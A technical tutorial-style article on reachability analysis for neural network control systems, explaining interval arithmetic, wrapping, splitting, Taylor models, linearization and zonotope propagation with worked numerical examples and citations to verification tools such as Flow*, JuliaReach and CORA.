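# Reachability analysis algorithms for neural network control systems

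## Which states can a plant under a neural controller reach?

A neural network control system consists of a physical system, called the plant, and a trained neural network that controls it. At fixed times, the network reads the plant's state (such as the positions and speeds of two cars) and computes a control input (such as an acceleration). Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate a slower controller, but neither method guarantees how the resulting system will behave. Reachability analysis provides a guarantee after training by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states.

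Some authors write "neural feedback system" or "neural feedback loop" for the same object. The developers of the main tools compare them each year in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, which tested four tools on 12 benchmark problems.

### The closed loop

The plant obeys a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x is the vector of state variables and u the vector of control inputs. A clock divides time into control steps of length τ. At time kτ the network N receives the state and returns u_k = N(x(kτ)). The actuator holds that value until time (k+1)τ while the state keeps changing according to x′ = f(x, u_k). *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) defines the loop this way and makes two common simplifying assumptions,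 that the network computes its output instantly and that nothing random disturbs the plant. There may also be fixed conversions between the network and the plant. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the control input is the network's output minus 10.

People ask two kinds of question about such a loop. The first, an avoid question, is whether every run stays outside an unsafe set for a given length of time. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, a lead car brakes suddenly, and the network-controlled car must keep a distance of at least 10 + 1.4v for five seconds, where v is the speed of the network-controlled car. The lead car may start anywhere between positions 90 and 110, and the network acts every tenth of a second, so a proof must cover 50 control steps. The second, a reach question, is whether every run enters a goal set. In another benchmark, a simple model of a car must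 reach a small box around the origin within ten seconds.

Simulation cannot prove that the answer to either question is yes, because the starting set holds infinitely many states and a simulator tries finitely many. Suppose a controller behaves well on the whole interval [−1, 1] except on a strip of width 0.000001, which a handful of neurons with large weights can produce. The probability that a million randomly drawn starting states all miss that strip is about 0.6. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that industry still relies on sampling because it scales. Sampling is also good at finding faults. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the deliberate search for a violating run falsification. They class it among the methods that give weaker guarantees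 than verification, because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

### Enclosures and verdicts

The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the loop can occupy at t, starting from anywhere in the initial set. An enclosure, or over-approximation, is a computed set that contains the reachable set and usually some unreachable states. A method is sound if its enclosures never leave out a reachable state. A flowpipe is a chain of enclosures that covers all times up to the horizon, including those between control steps.

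Nearly all the tools work one control step at a time, and induction shows why that suffices. Let F(x) be the state one control step after x, and let F(S) be the set of all F(x) with x in S. Suppose a procedure G takes any set S and returns a set G(S) that contains F(S). The tool starts from a set E₀ that contains the initial set X₀ and computes E_{k+1} = G(E_k) at each step. Let R_k be the true reachable set after k steps, so R₀ = X₀ lies in E₀. If R_k lies in E_k, then R_{k+1} = F(R_k) lies in F(E_k), which lies in G(E_k) = E_{k+1}. So R_k lies in E_k for every k. If the procedure also encloses all states that the plant passes through during a step that starts in E_k, the union of these enclosures contains every state reached during the run.

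The argument requires only that G be sound on a single step, so a sound tool is easy to build from existing parts. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a general scheme that alternates between two components, one that encloses the network's output and one that encloses the plant's motion. However, the induction does not keep the enclosures tight. Any unreachable states in E_k go into the next application of G as if they were reachable.

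An avoid question receives the verdict "verified", one of three possible verdicts, if the flowpipe does not touch the unsafe set. A reach question receives it if, at some time, the enclosure lies entirely inside the goal set. This second test is stricter than the reach property as Akinwande and colleagues define it, which allows each starting state to arrive at its own time. A loop whose runs all pass through the goal at different times would satisfy that property but fail the test.

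The verdict "falsified" requires one concrete run that violates the property. An ordinary simulation is not quite enough, because rounding and integration errors could push the computed run across a boundary that the real run does not cross. Two of the competing tools, CORA and JuliaReach, therefore recompute a suspicious run with set-based analysis before they report it, as Sasaki and colleagues explain. The verdict is "unknown" if the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set or extends outside the goal set, and nobody has found a violating run. Overlap alone is not evidence of danger, because the overlapping part may consist entirely of states the loop never reaches.

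### Two small loops, worked with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute enclosures. Each quantity becomes a range, and each operation combines the ranges in the worst case: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Two loops with a single state variable show what goes wrong. In both, the plant is x′ = u and the control step lasts one second, so the next state is exactly x + u.

Example A has the initial set [−1, 1] and the controller u = −ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the most common activation function in these networks. If x is positive, the controller cancels it and the next state is 0. If x is negative, the control input is 0 and the state does not change. The next state is therefore min(x, 0), and the true reachable set is [−1, 0] at every step after the first state. Interval arithmetic instead gives ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so u is in [−1, 0] and x + u is in [−2, 1].

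Example B has the smooth controller u = −tanh(x) and the initial set [0.8, 1.2]. The next state x − tanh(x) increases with x, so evaluating it at the two endpoints gives the true next set, about [0.136, 0.366]. Interval arithmetic bounds tanh(x) within about [0.664, 0.834] and the next state within about [−0.034, 0.536].

| After step | A, true | A, intervals | B, true (about) | B, intervals (about) |
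|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| 1 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | [0.136, 0.366] | [−0.034, 0.536] |
| 2 | [−1, 0] | [−3, 1] | [0.0008, 0.0156] | [−0.524, 0.570] |
| 3 | [−1, 0] | [−4, 1] | between 0 and 0.000002 | [−1.039, 1.050] |

In Example A, if the unsafe set is x ≤ −1.5, the loop is safe, but interval analysis returns "unknown" after one step. The same happens in Example B if the property is that the state never drops below 0.

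Holding the input between readings also changes the reachable set in Example A. If the controller acted continuously, a positive state would decay exponentially instead of landing on 0, and the true set after one second would be about [−1, 0.368]. A proof about one version of the loop therefore may not hold for the other. Of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax handles only controllers that act continuously, and its developers analyse each benchmark in that form.

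### Lost dependency

The state −2 in Example A would require x = −1 and u = −1 together, but the controller outputs −1 only when x = 1. Interval addition combines every x with every u, including pairs that never occur together. It discards the dependency, which is the relation between quantities computed from the same state. In Example B, the initial set is 0.4 wide and the range of tanh over it is about 0.17 wide. Because the control input falls as the state rises, the true width after one step is the difference between these widths, about 0.23, but interval arithmetic gives their sum, about 0.57.

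A feedback loop makes this much worse than in a one-off calculation. The enclosure after one step is the input to the next, for both the plant and the network. The analysis of the network therefore covers states that the plant cannot reach, and its output range includes controls that the network would never output. In Example A, the true state is at most 0 after one second, and the ReLU neuron is inactive from then on. In the interval computation, the upper end stays at 1, so the neuron remains unstable (its input could have either sign) and each step adds another spurious unit at the lower end.

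Suppose the same plant has a linear controller u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1. The true next state is (1 − k)x, so each step multiplies the width of the reachable set by 1 − k. The width of the interval enclosure is instead multiplied by 1 + k. With k = 0.5, ten steps shrink the true set to about a thousandth of its original width and expand the enclosure to about 58 times that width. Within this range, a larger k pulls the state toward the origin faster but also makes the enclosure grow faster. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) notes that using only the network's output range amounts to treating the controller as an adversary.

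How much dependency interval arithmetic loses depends on how the formula is written. Jafarpour and colleagues give the example of a function whose first component is (x₁ + x₂)², for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic on this form gives [0, 4], which is exact. On the expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives [−2, 4], because it treats the three terms as if they varied independently. Rewriting can help with a short formula, but there is no obvious way to rewrite a network with hundreds of neurons. Methods that give tighter bounds track the dependency explicitly.

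### The wrapping effect

A second source of growth, enclosing the set in a new box at each step, occurs even without a network. If a plant rotates the state by 45 degrees in each step, a square with sides parallel to the axes becomes a tilted square of the same size, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives a box with sides twice as long as the original square's. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is the original square, but the enclosing box is 16 times as wide. Dividing the full turn into more, smaller steps makes the final box even larger, and its width approaches e^(2π), or about 535, times the original.

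This is the wrapping effect, error that grows because the method repeatedly encloses a set in a simpler shape that does not fit it. It does not arise in one dimension, because the reachable sets of Examples A and B are themselves intervals. All the excess in those examples comes from lost dependency. In higher dimensions, wrapping and lost dependency occur together, and authors do not always separate them. Schilling and colleagues use the term for the error that builds up when a tool for the plant and a tool for the network exchange sets in each control step, and every conversion between their set representations loses some dependency.

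Boxes that can tilt would entirely remove the error caused by the rotation, and the tools differ largely in the shapes they use. Richer shapes take more memory, and their descriptions tend to grow with every step, so most tools simplify them from time to time, which reintroduces some wrapping.

### Splitting

The other general remedy is to split the set into pieces, enclose the image of each piece separately, and take the union. This is sound because every state lies in some piece. In Example A, we can split the initial set at 0. On [−1, 0] the neuron is inactive and the interval result, [−1, 0], is exact. Splitting [0, 1] into ten pieces of width 0.1 gives [−0.1, 0.1] for each piece after one step. The union is [−1, 0.1], compared with [−2, 1] without splitting. In Example B, splitting the set into four equal pieces shrinks the enclosure from about [−0.034, 0.536] to about [0.084, 0.400],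 which proves that the state is still positive after one step.

Splitting the initial set once only delays the growth of the enclosure. In Example A, each positive piece becomes [−0.2, 0.1] after the second step and [−0.3, 0.1] after the third. The union stays at [−1, 0.1] through step 10, but then its lower end starts to move again, and at step 15 the enclosure touches the unsafe set x ≤ −1.5. One can split again along the way or start with finer pieces, but both require more runs.

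The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives a hundred pieces for two variables and a trillion for 12. Practical methods therefore split the initial set selectively. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps a symbol for each source of uncertainty throughout the loop. These symbols preserve linear dependencies between plant and controller and guide the partition of the initial set.

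### How far exact computation goes

In some cases, one can compute reachable sets exactly and doesn't need enclosures. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that when the set of active neurons is fixed, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore maps a polyhedron (a set defined by linear inequalities) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant moves in discrete steps under a piecewise linear rule, every reachable set is also a finite union of polyhedra, and a program can list them. This applies to Example A, where one cut at 0 gives the exact answer.

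Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute in closed form the exact set of states from which a loop with a linear plant enters a given target one step later. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. In a hybrid zonotope, some factors may take only the values −1 and 1, which makes the representation more compact because one expression can describe many pieces.

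The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and each control step can split every existing piece again. Schilling and colleagues point out that the number of polytopes may grow exponentially with the size of the network. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem in general. Deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can map a given input polyhedron into a given output polyhedron is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly.

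Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that reachability is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are small programs that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Whether such a program halts is known to be undecidable. They build a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs, for the current line number and the two counters, so that one pass through the network carries out one instruction. The plant copies the control input into the state. The loop reaches a state with the final line number exactly when the program halts.

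A network with six hidden layers and integer weights is enough, and a second construction uses one very wide hidden layer. In both, the initial set is a single point, so the difficulty comes from unlimited time alone, not from the size of that set or the complexity of the plant.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that reachability is semi-decidable for a class of plants that switch between finitely many linear rules. An algorithm can test for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on whether the target is reachable in exactly k steps. It stops if it finds such a k and otherwise runs forever. With a fixed horizon the search always ends, so the bounded question is decidable for these plants, though answering it can take a lot of computation. This is one good reason why the benchmarks use horizons of five or 20 seconds instead of covering all time.

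Exact reachability for nonlinear differential equations is undecidable in general even without a network, and *ReachNN* (2019) concludes that the same holds for loops with a neural controller, which are at least as expressive. Smooth activation functions raise a separate difficulty. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that exactly deciding the properties of networks whose activations may include sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed and that has been open since the 1950s: whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. (*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer under extra conditions.) If one accepts a small error in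 the output bounds, the problem for the network alone is again NP-complete. Example B shows why tolerance matters, since its exact lower end after one step, 0.8 − tanh(0.8), has no finite decimal expansion and a program can only bracket it.

### Enclosing the outputs or enclosing the function

Enclosures are unavoidable for most plants, and a method can enclose either the network's output set or the function from state to control. Enclosing the output set gives a single range that contains the control input for every state in a given set. Enclosing the function gives a simple function p, such as a polynomial, and a known bound on the difference between p(x) and the control input at each state x in the set.

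An output range and an enclosure of the controller function give different state sets when the plant combines x and u. On the plant x′ = u, an output range [a, b] leads to the next state x + [a, b], which adds the full width b − a to the width of the state set. A function enclosure p(x) + [−e, e] leads to x + p(x) + [−e, e]. The terms x and p(x) can partly cancel, as they do in the real loop, and only the error band, of width 2e, varies independently. For the linear controller u = −0.5x, the enclosure is exact, while the output range makes the set 1.5 times as wide at every step.

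*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) compares the two options on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a rotating weight has to bring a cart on a spring to rest. The plant has four state variables, the network has three hidden layers with 300 neurons in all, and the control step lasts one second. The initial set was 0.01 wide in each variable. When the analysis used the network's output range, the error grew too large for the plant tool after two control steps. When it used a polynomial with a rigorous error bound instead, it went past 20 steps and stayed tight. Both variants used the same plant tool, so the difference comes from how they treated the network. The paper also reports highly inaccurate results from the output range on all its other benchmarks.

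That comparison dates from 2019, and methods for bounding a network's output have improved since. Wang and colleagues expect range-based analysis to benefit from these improvements, but they still see errors accumulate heavily when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Enclosing functions can be slow, because the polynomials have many variables and take a long time to multiply and compose.

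The line between methods that enclose functions and methods that enclose ranges is not sharp. Jafarpour and colleagues put JuliaReach in the first group, while Wang and colleagues put it in the second. A tool can keep the dependency among the state variables and lose part of the dependency between state and control, or keep both for one control step and lose them at the next. It is more useful to ask which dependencies a method keeps, and for how many steps, than which group it belongs to.

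## Enclosing the plant's motion between control steps

Once the network has chosen the control input u, the tool has to enclose every solution of the plant's equation x′ = f(x, u) for a given set of starting states and possible inputs, both at the end of the control step and at all times in between. Since u is constant during the step, a tool can treat it as one more state variable with u′ = 0, which reduces the problem to enclosing the solutions of x′ = f(x). If the plant moves too fast for one enclosure to cover a whole control step, the tool divides the step into shorter integration steps.

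### Linear plants

A linear plant obeys x′ = Ax for a matrix A, and its state at time t is e^(At)x(0). The matrix exponential e^(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the initial set by e^(At) gives the reachable set at time t exactly, apart from rounding. This takes little computation with zonotopes, because the tool only multiplies the centre and each of the vectors by the matrix, and the result is again a zonotope. A linear plant therefore adds no error at the sampling times unless the tool simplifies its sets.

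Enclosing the state between control steps takes more care than enclosing it at the steps. Suppose the plant moves the state around a circle of radius 1 at one radian per second, starting at (1, 0). After π seconds the state is at (−1, 0). These two sampled points don't determine the half circle between them, and the straight line joining them passes through the origin, which is one unit from the true path.

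Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use a standard method to enclose the motion of a plant without inputs during a time step δ. They take the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing both) of the initial set X₀ and the set e^(Aδ)X₀ + E. The box E, centred at the origin, bounds how far a path can bend away from the straight line between its endpoints. To find its size, they enclose A²X₀, the set of possible accelerations at the start, in a box centred at the origin and multiply that box by δ²/2 + |A|δ³/6 + |A|²δ⁴/24 + …, where |A| contains the absolute values of A's entries.

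For the circle and a step of 0.1 seconds, the box E extends about 0.005 in one direction and 0.0002 in the other, while the true path bends away from a straight line by at most 0.00125. Halving the step shrinks the box to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps. With a single step of π seconds, the box would extend more than 10 units in one direction and more than 8 in the other, too large to be useful. In Examples A and B from the previous section, A² is zero once u counts as a state variable, so the state moves in a straight line from x to x + u and the box vanishes.

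The right step length depends on how close the plant comes to the unsafe set. Bjørn and colleagues start with long steps, and if an enclosure touches the unsafe set, they go back one step and try a shorter one. Each candidate length is twice the next shorter one, so its matrix exponential is the square of the shorter one's. However, a flowpipe computed for one safety property may be too coarse for another.

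### Taylor models

Most nonlinear equations have no closed-form solution, so tools approximate their solutions with polynomials and bound the error. A Taylor model of a function g over a domain D consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan also require p to match the derivatives of g at the centre of D up to a chosen order. Wang and colleagues point out that p can be any polynomial, because soundness depends only on the inclusion of g(x) in p(x) + I over D.

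Taylor models over the same domain can be added and multiplied:

- (p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)
- (p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, B(p₂)I₁ + B(p₁)I₂ + I₁I₂)

Here B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on D. Multiplication raises the degree, so the tool truncates the product by removing the terms above a chosen degree, bounding them by an interval, and adding that interval to the remainder. For example, let D be [−1, 1] and square the Taylor model (1 + x, [−0.1, 0.1]). The polynomial becomes 1 + 2x + x². Since 1 + x lies in [0, 2], the remainder becomes [−0.2, 0.2] + [−0.2, 0.2] + [−0.01, 0.01] = [−0.41, 0.41]. Truncating to degree 1 moves x², which lies in [0, 1], into the remainder and leaves (1 + 2x, [−0.41, 1.41]).

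The polynomial part of a Taylor model keeps track of shared variables, so subtracting x from itself gives exactly 0. The remainders are ordinary intervals and never cancel, so a Taylor model is tight only while the polynomial accounts for most of the function.

Polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation because they can have so many terms. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 12 state variables and time has 2,380. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) attributes the efficiency of Taylor models to moving terms with small coefficients into the remainder. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) goes further and keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, a few quadratic ones. Every Taylor model then has the same size, and a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel.

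### Finding a remainder

The plant x′ = −x² has the exact solution x(t) = x₀/(1 + x₀t), where x₀ is the starting state. For the initial set [0.9, 1.1], the true set after one step of 0.1 seconds is about [0.826, 0.991].

When the formula for the solution is unknown, a tool can build the polynomial with the Picard operator. Given any guess g(x, t) at the solution, the operator returns x + ∫f(g(x, s))ds, with s running from 0 to t. It starts from x and adds up the velocities along the guessed path. The true solution is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. From the constant guess g = x, the operator returns x − x²t. A second application gives x − x²t + x³t² − x⁴t³/3, whose first three terms match the Taylor series of the solution. Chen and colleagues show that n applications are enough for a polynomial of order n. For this example we can stop at p = x − x²t.

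To find a remainder, the tool guesses an interval I and considers every path of the form p + e, where e is a continuous function of time with values in I. It applies the operator to all of them at once and subtracts p from the result, which leaves

x³t² − x⁴t³/3 − ∫(2pe + e²)ds.

The first two terms together lie between 0 and 0.0129 throughout the step. The integral depends on the guess I. With I = [−0.01, 0.01], the whole expression lies in [−0.0023, 0.0151], which extends beyond I, so the test fails. The tool doubles the guess to [−0.02, 0.02] and obtains [−0.0045, 0.0173], which lies inside the new guess.

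This containment proves that the solution lies in p + I. The operator maps paths in p + I to paths in p + I, so by Schauder's fixed-point theorem it leaves one of them unchanged, and that path is the solution. The tool can then use the smaller interval as the next guess and repeat. In this example the remainder settles near [−0.0030, 0.0135]. At the end of the step, p = x − 0.1x² ranges over [0.819, 0.979], so the enclosure is about [0.816, 0.993]. The first guess can be much wider than necessary. In Chen and colleagues' example, x′ = 1 + x², applying the operator once shrinks the guess from [−1, 1] to [−0.6, 0.82].

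For this plant, Taylor's theorem gives a slightly better remainder. The error at time t is t² times the cube of the state at some moment during the step. The state stays positive and never exceeds 1.1, so the error after 0.1 seconds lies in [0, 0.0134], and the enclosure is about [0.819, 0.993]. However, a correct remainder can still fail the Picard test. The interval [0, 0.0134] fails as a remainder for the whole step because, if e equalled 0.0134 from the start, the operator would return a path that dips slightly below p.

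Enlarging the guess does not always work either. In this example, the integral can be up to about 2.2h times as large as I, where h is the step length. For h = 0.1 the factor is 0.22, and a large enough I contains the result. For h = 0.5 the factor is 1.1, so no I is large enough and the tool has to take a shorter step.

A higher order makes the enclosure much tighter. The polynomial x − x²t + x³t² − x⁴t³, with the remainder from Taylor's theorem, gives about [0.8256, 0.9911]. But a higher order cannot compensate for a step that is too long, because the Taylor series in t converges only for xt < 1, even though the exact solution exists for all positive times. For x = 1.1, the series converges only up to about 0.91 seconds.

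The same limit applies to wide sets. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, enclose 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. Chebyshev polynomials approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point, and their enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar chose this function to expose the weakness of the Taylor enclosure, and they find no difference between the two kinds of polynomial when the plant's update rule is a polynomial.

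### Joining the steps into a flowpipe

The Taylor model p(x, t) + I covers every time in the step, so the tool need not treat intermediate times separately. Setting t = h gives a Taylor model of the state at the end of the step, which the tool substitutes into the polynomial for the next step. Every later state remains a function of the original initial state, plus a remainder. If the plant tilts or bends the set, the polynomials follow the new shape. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) says the technique avoids the wrapping effect "to very high order".

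The remainder is still a box, so it is subject to the wrapping effect. Many tools limit this by preconditioning, which splits each Taylor model into two. One converts the original variables to local coordinates that suit the current set, and the other carries those coordinates through the step. The resulting flowpipes are tighter but harder to use. For example, *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) explains that checking a Flow* flowpipe accurately against an unsafe set requires multiplying out each pair first, which can take a lot of computation.

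In a neural control loop, the chain of substitutions has to pass through the network at the end of every control step. If the network analysis encloses the function from state to control, the tool can substitute that enclosure too. POLAR computes such an enclosure by propagating Taylor models through the network layer by layer. If the analysis gives only an output range, the tool has to introduce the control u as a new variable, however accurate the plant's Taylor models are.

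The best-known Taylor-model implementation is Flow*, which Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan present in a paper of the same name. It can adapt the step length and polynomial order as it runs. POLAR and CROWN-Reach build on Flow*. JuliaReach has its own algorithm, TMJets, and Ariadne is a third implementation.

Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach all aim to be sound, including against rounding errors, but they are complicated programs. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) presents a formally verified checker that repeats the Picard test on a tool's finished output. The paper tests it on 17 flowpipes for standard plants without neural controllers. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach.

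A rejected flowpipe may still be a valid enclosure, just as [0, 0.0134] was a valid remainder above. But Qian and Platzer also found enclosures that are definitely wrong. On x′ = x² with x(0) in [7/8, 9/8], Flow* returned an upper bound that a true solution exceeds by about 0.00000013. When a safety boundary was placed in that gap, Flow* declared a run safe even though it crosses the boundary. An integration routine that JuliaReach uses was off by about 0.0000018 on the same equation. Errors this small would rarely change a verdict, since most safety margins are far larger, but they come from software faults and aren't guaranteed to stay small on other problems.

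### Linearizing the plant

The other main approach, conservative linearization, replaces the nonlinear equation with a linear one and adds a set that bounds the difference. The tool picks a point x* near the middle of the states the plant will visit during the step and uses f(x*) + f′(x*)(x − x*) in place of f(x). For a plant with one variable, the error is half the second derivative of f, taken somewhere between x* and x, times (x − x*)². The tool bounds this error over the whole set of states, treats it as an unknown disturbance within that bound, and applies the methods for linear plants.

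For x′ = −x², suppose the state stays within [0.8, 1.1] during the step, and linearize at 0.95. The equation becomes x′ = 0.9025 − 1.9x − w, where w = (x − 0.95)² lies in [0, 0.0225]. Solving it for the extreme values of w gives about [0.824, 0.992] after 0.1 seconds. The bound on w depends on the assumed range, so the tool must check that range afterwards. The assumption holds here because no solution of the new equation leaves [0.8, 1.1] during the step. If one did, the tool would start again with a larger range.

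| Method, for x′ = −x² after 0.1 seconds | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| True set | [0.8257, 0.9910] |
| Interval bounds on the velocity | [0.7790, 1.0394] |
| x − 0.1x², remainder from the Picard test | [0.8160, 0.9925] |
| x − 0.1x², remainder from Taylor's theorem | [0.8190, 0.9924] |
| Third-order polynomial in t, remainder from Taylor's theorem | [0.8256, 0.9911] |
| Conservative linearization | [0.8244, 0.9919] |

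Linearization does better here than the first-order Taylor models because it treats time exactly. However, its error grows with the square of the distance from x*, so it is less accurate for wide sets. If the initial set is [0.5, 1.5], five times as wide, the disturbance adds about 0.025 to the width of the enclosure instead of 0.002. The remainder of the third-order Taylor model stays below 0.001.

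Splitting the set helps for the same reason, because halving its width cuts the error to about a quarter. *Set-Based Reachability for Low-Thrust Spacecraft in Two-Body and Cislunar Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that splits a zonotope whenever the error bound exceeds a tolerance, along the direction that contributes most to the error. *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) applies a similar rule to hypersonic re-entry vehicles. One can also keep the quadratic or higher terms of f and bound only the remainder. This calls for sets that can be non-convex, such as the polynomial zonotopes that CORA uses.

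### Proofs about a discrete-time model

Some tools replace the plant's differential equation with an update rule, so they only have to enclose the values of a formula. The simplest is Euler's rule, x_{k+1} = x_k + h·f(x_k, u_k), which assumes that the velocity stays constant for h seconds.

For x′ = −x² and h = 0.1, Euler's rule is x − 0.1x², the same polynomial as before but without a remainder. It maps [0.9, 1.1] exactly onto [0.819, 0.979], but the plant reaches states up to 0.991. A tool could therefore correctly prove that the Euler model is below 0.98 after one step, although the plant can exceed 0.98. The rule also does not consistently err on the safe side. For the circular motion above with h = 0.1, it moves the state outward, and after 63 steps, about one full turn, the state is 37 per cent too far from the centre.

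A proof about the discrete model doesn't cover the times between updates either, however accurate the rule is. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) makes the same distinction for linear plants between dense-time analysis, which covers all trajectories at all times, and discrete-time analysis, which covers only the sampling instants.

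Xie and Alanwar prove their results for discrete models and explain how to extend such a proof to the continuous plant. At each step, the tool adds a set that contains every possible difference between the update rule and the true solution. For the Euler model of x′ = −x², the interval [0, 0.0134] is such a set, and adding it gives back the first-order Taylor enclosure. The proof then holds for the plant at the sampling times, and enclosing the motion within each step extends it to all times. Xie and Alanwar leave out both the error set and the enclosure within steps, because these would be the same for the two kinds of polynomial they compare. They use a fourth-order Runge–Kutta rule, whose error per step shrinks with the fifth power of h, compared with the square of h for Euler's rule.

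## Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant: JuliaReach

Taylor models suit a plant with a few state variables, but a network with hundreds of neurons is easier to enclose with linear expressions. JuliaReach, an open-source toolbox written in Julia, therefore uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Passing sets between the two at every control step is the difficult part.

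### Passing a zonotope through a network

A zonotope is the set of all points c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the fixed vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators, and each factor ζⱼ ranges from −1 to 1.

Each layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, and then applies the activation function to each entry. As with a linear plant, the map Wx + b turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁ to Wgₚ. All neurons share the same factors, so terms can cancel in later layers. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], two neurons compute x + 2 and x + 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The difference is always 1. Zonotopes give (2 + ζ) − (1 + ζ) = 1, while intervals give [1, 3] − [0, 2] = [−1, 3].

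The activation function is harder to handle, because it usually maps a zonotope to a set that isn't a zonotope. For each neuron, the tool computes the range [l, u] of the input z by adding the absolute values of the generators' entries for that neuron, then subtracting the sum from the centre's entry to get l and adding it to get u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the tool replaces ReLU with a linear function and an error term.

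To find the best linear function, subtract λz from ReLU(z) for some slope λ between 0 and 1. The difference is 0 at z = 0 and grows in both directions, to −λl at the left end of the range and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The larger of these two values is the width of the error band. The band is narrowest when they are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l). The difference then lies between 0 and −λl, so

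ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με, where μ = −λl/2 and ε lies in [−1, 1].

The term λz keeps all the old factors. The error term με adds one new factor, ε, and one new generator of length μ, which affects only this neuron's output.

In Example A, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε. The next state is 0.5x − 0.25 − 0.25ε, which lies in [−1, 0.5]. The true set is [−1, 0], and interval arithmetic gives [−2, 1]. If the enclosure is [−1, a] with a > 0, the same calculation gives [−1, a/(a + 1)] for the next step, so the enclosure after k steps is [−1, 1/(k + 1)]. The lower bound stays at −1, which proves that the loop avoids x ≤ −1.5 for any number of steps. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this even for the first step.

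A drawback of the relaxation is that it can return negative values, which ReLU never does. At x = −1 and ε = −1, it returns −0.5. Its output range is [−0.5, 1], compared with [0, 1] for intervals. The zonotope is tighter in Example A only because it keeps track of how each output depends on x.

### Sigmoid and tanh

For sigmoid and tanh, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* uses the slope α = min(φ′(l), φ′(u)), where φ is the activation function. Both functions are steepest at 0 and flatten on either side, so their slope on [l, u] is never less than α. The difference φ(z) − αz therefore never decreases as z grows, and its values run from φ(l) − αl to φ(u) − αu. The midpoint of these two values is the constant term, and half the distance between them is the length of the new generator. Neither function is exactly linear on any range, so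 every neuron adds a generator, not only the unstable ones.

In Example B, α is about 0.305 and the error term is ±0.024. The next state lies in about [0.088, 0.414], so it is still positive, which could not be proved with intervals without splitting. The second step gives about [−0.028, 0.050], which contains negative values, so it does not prove that the state stays positive.

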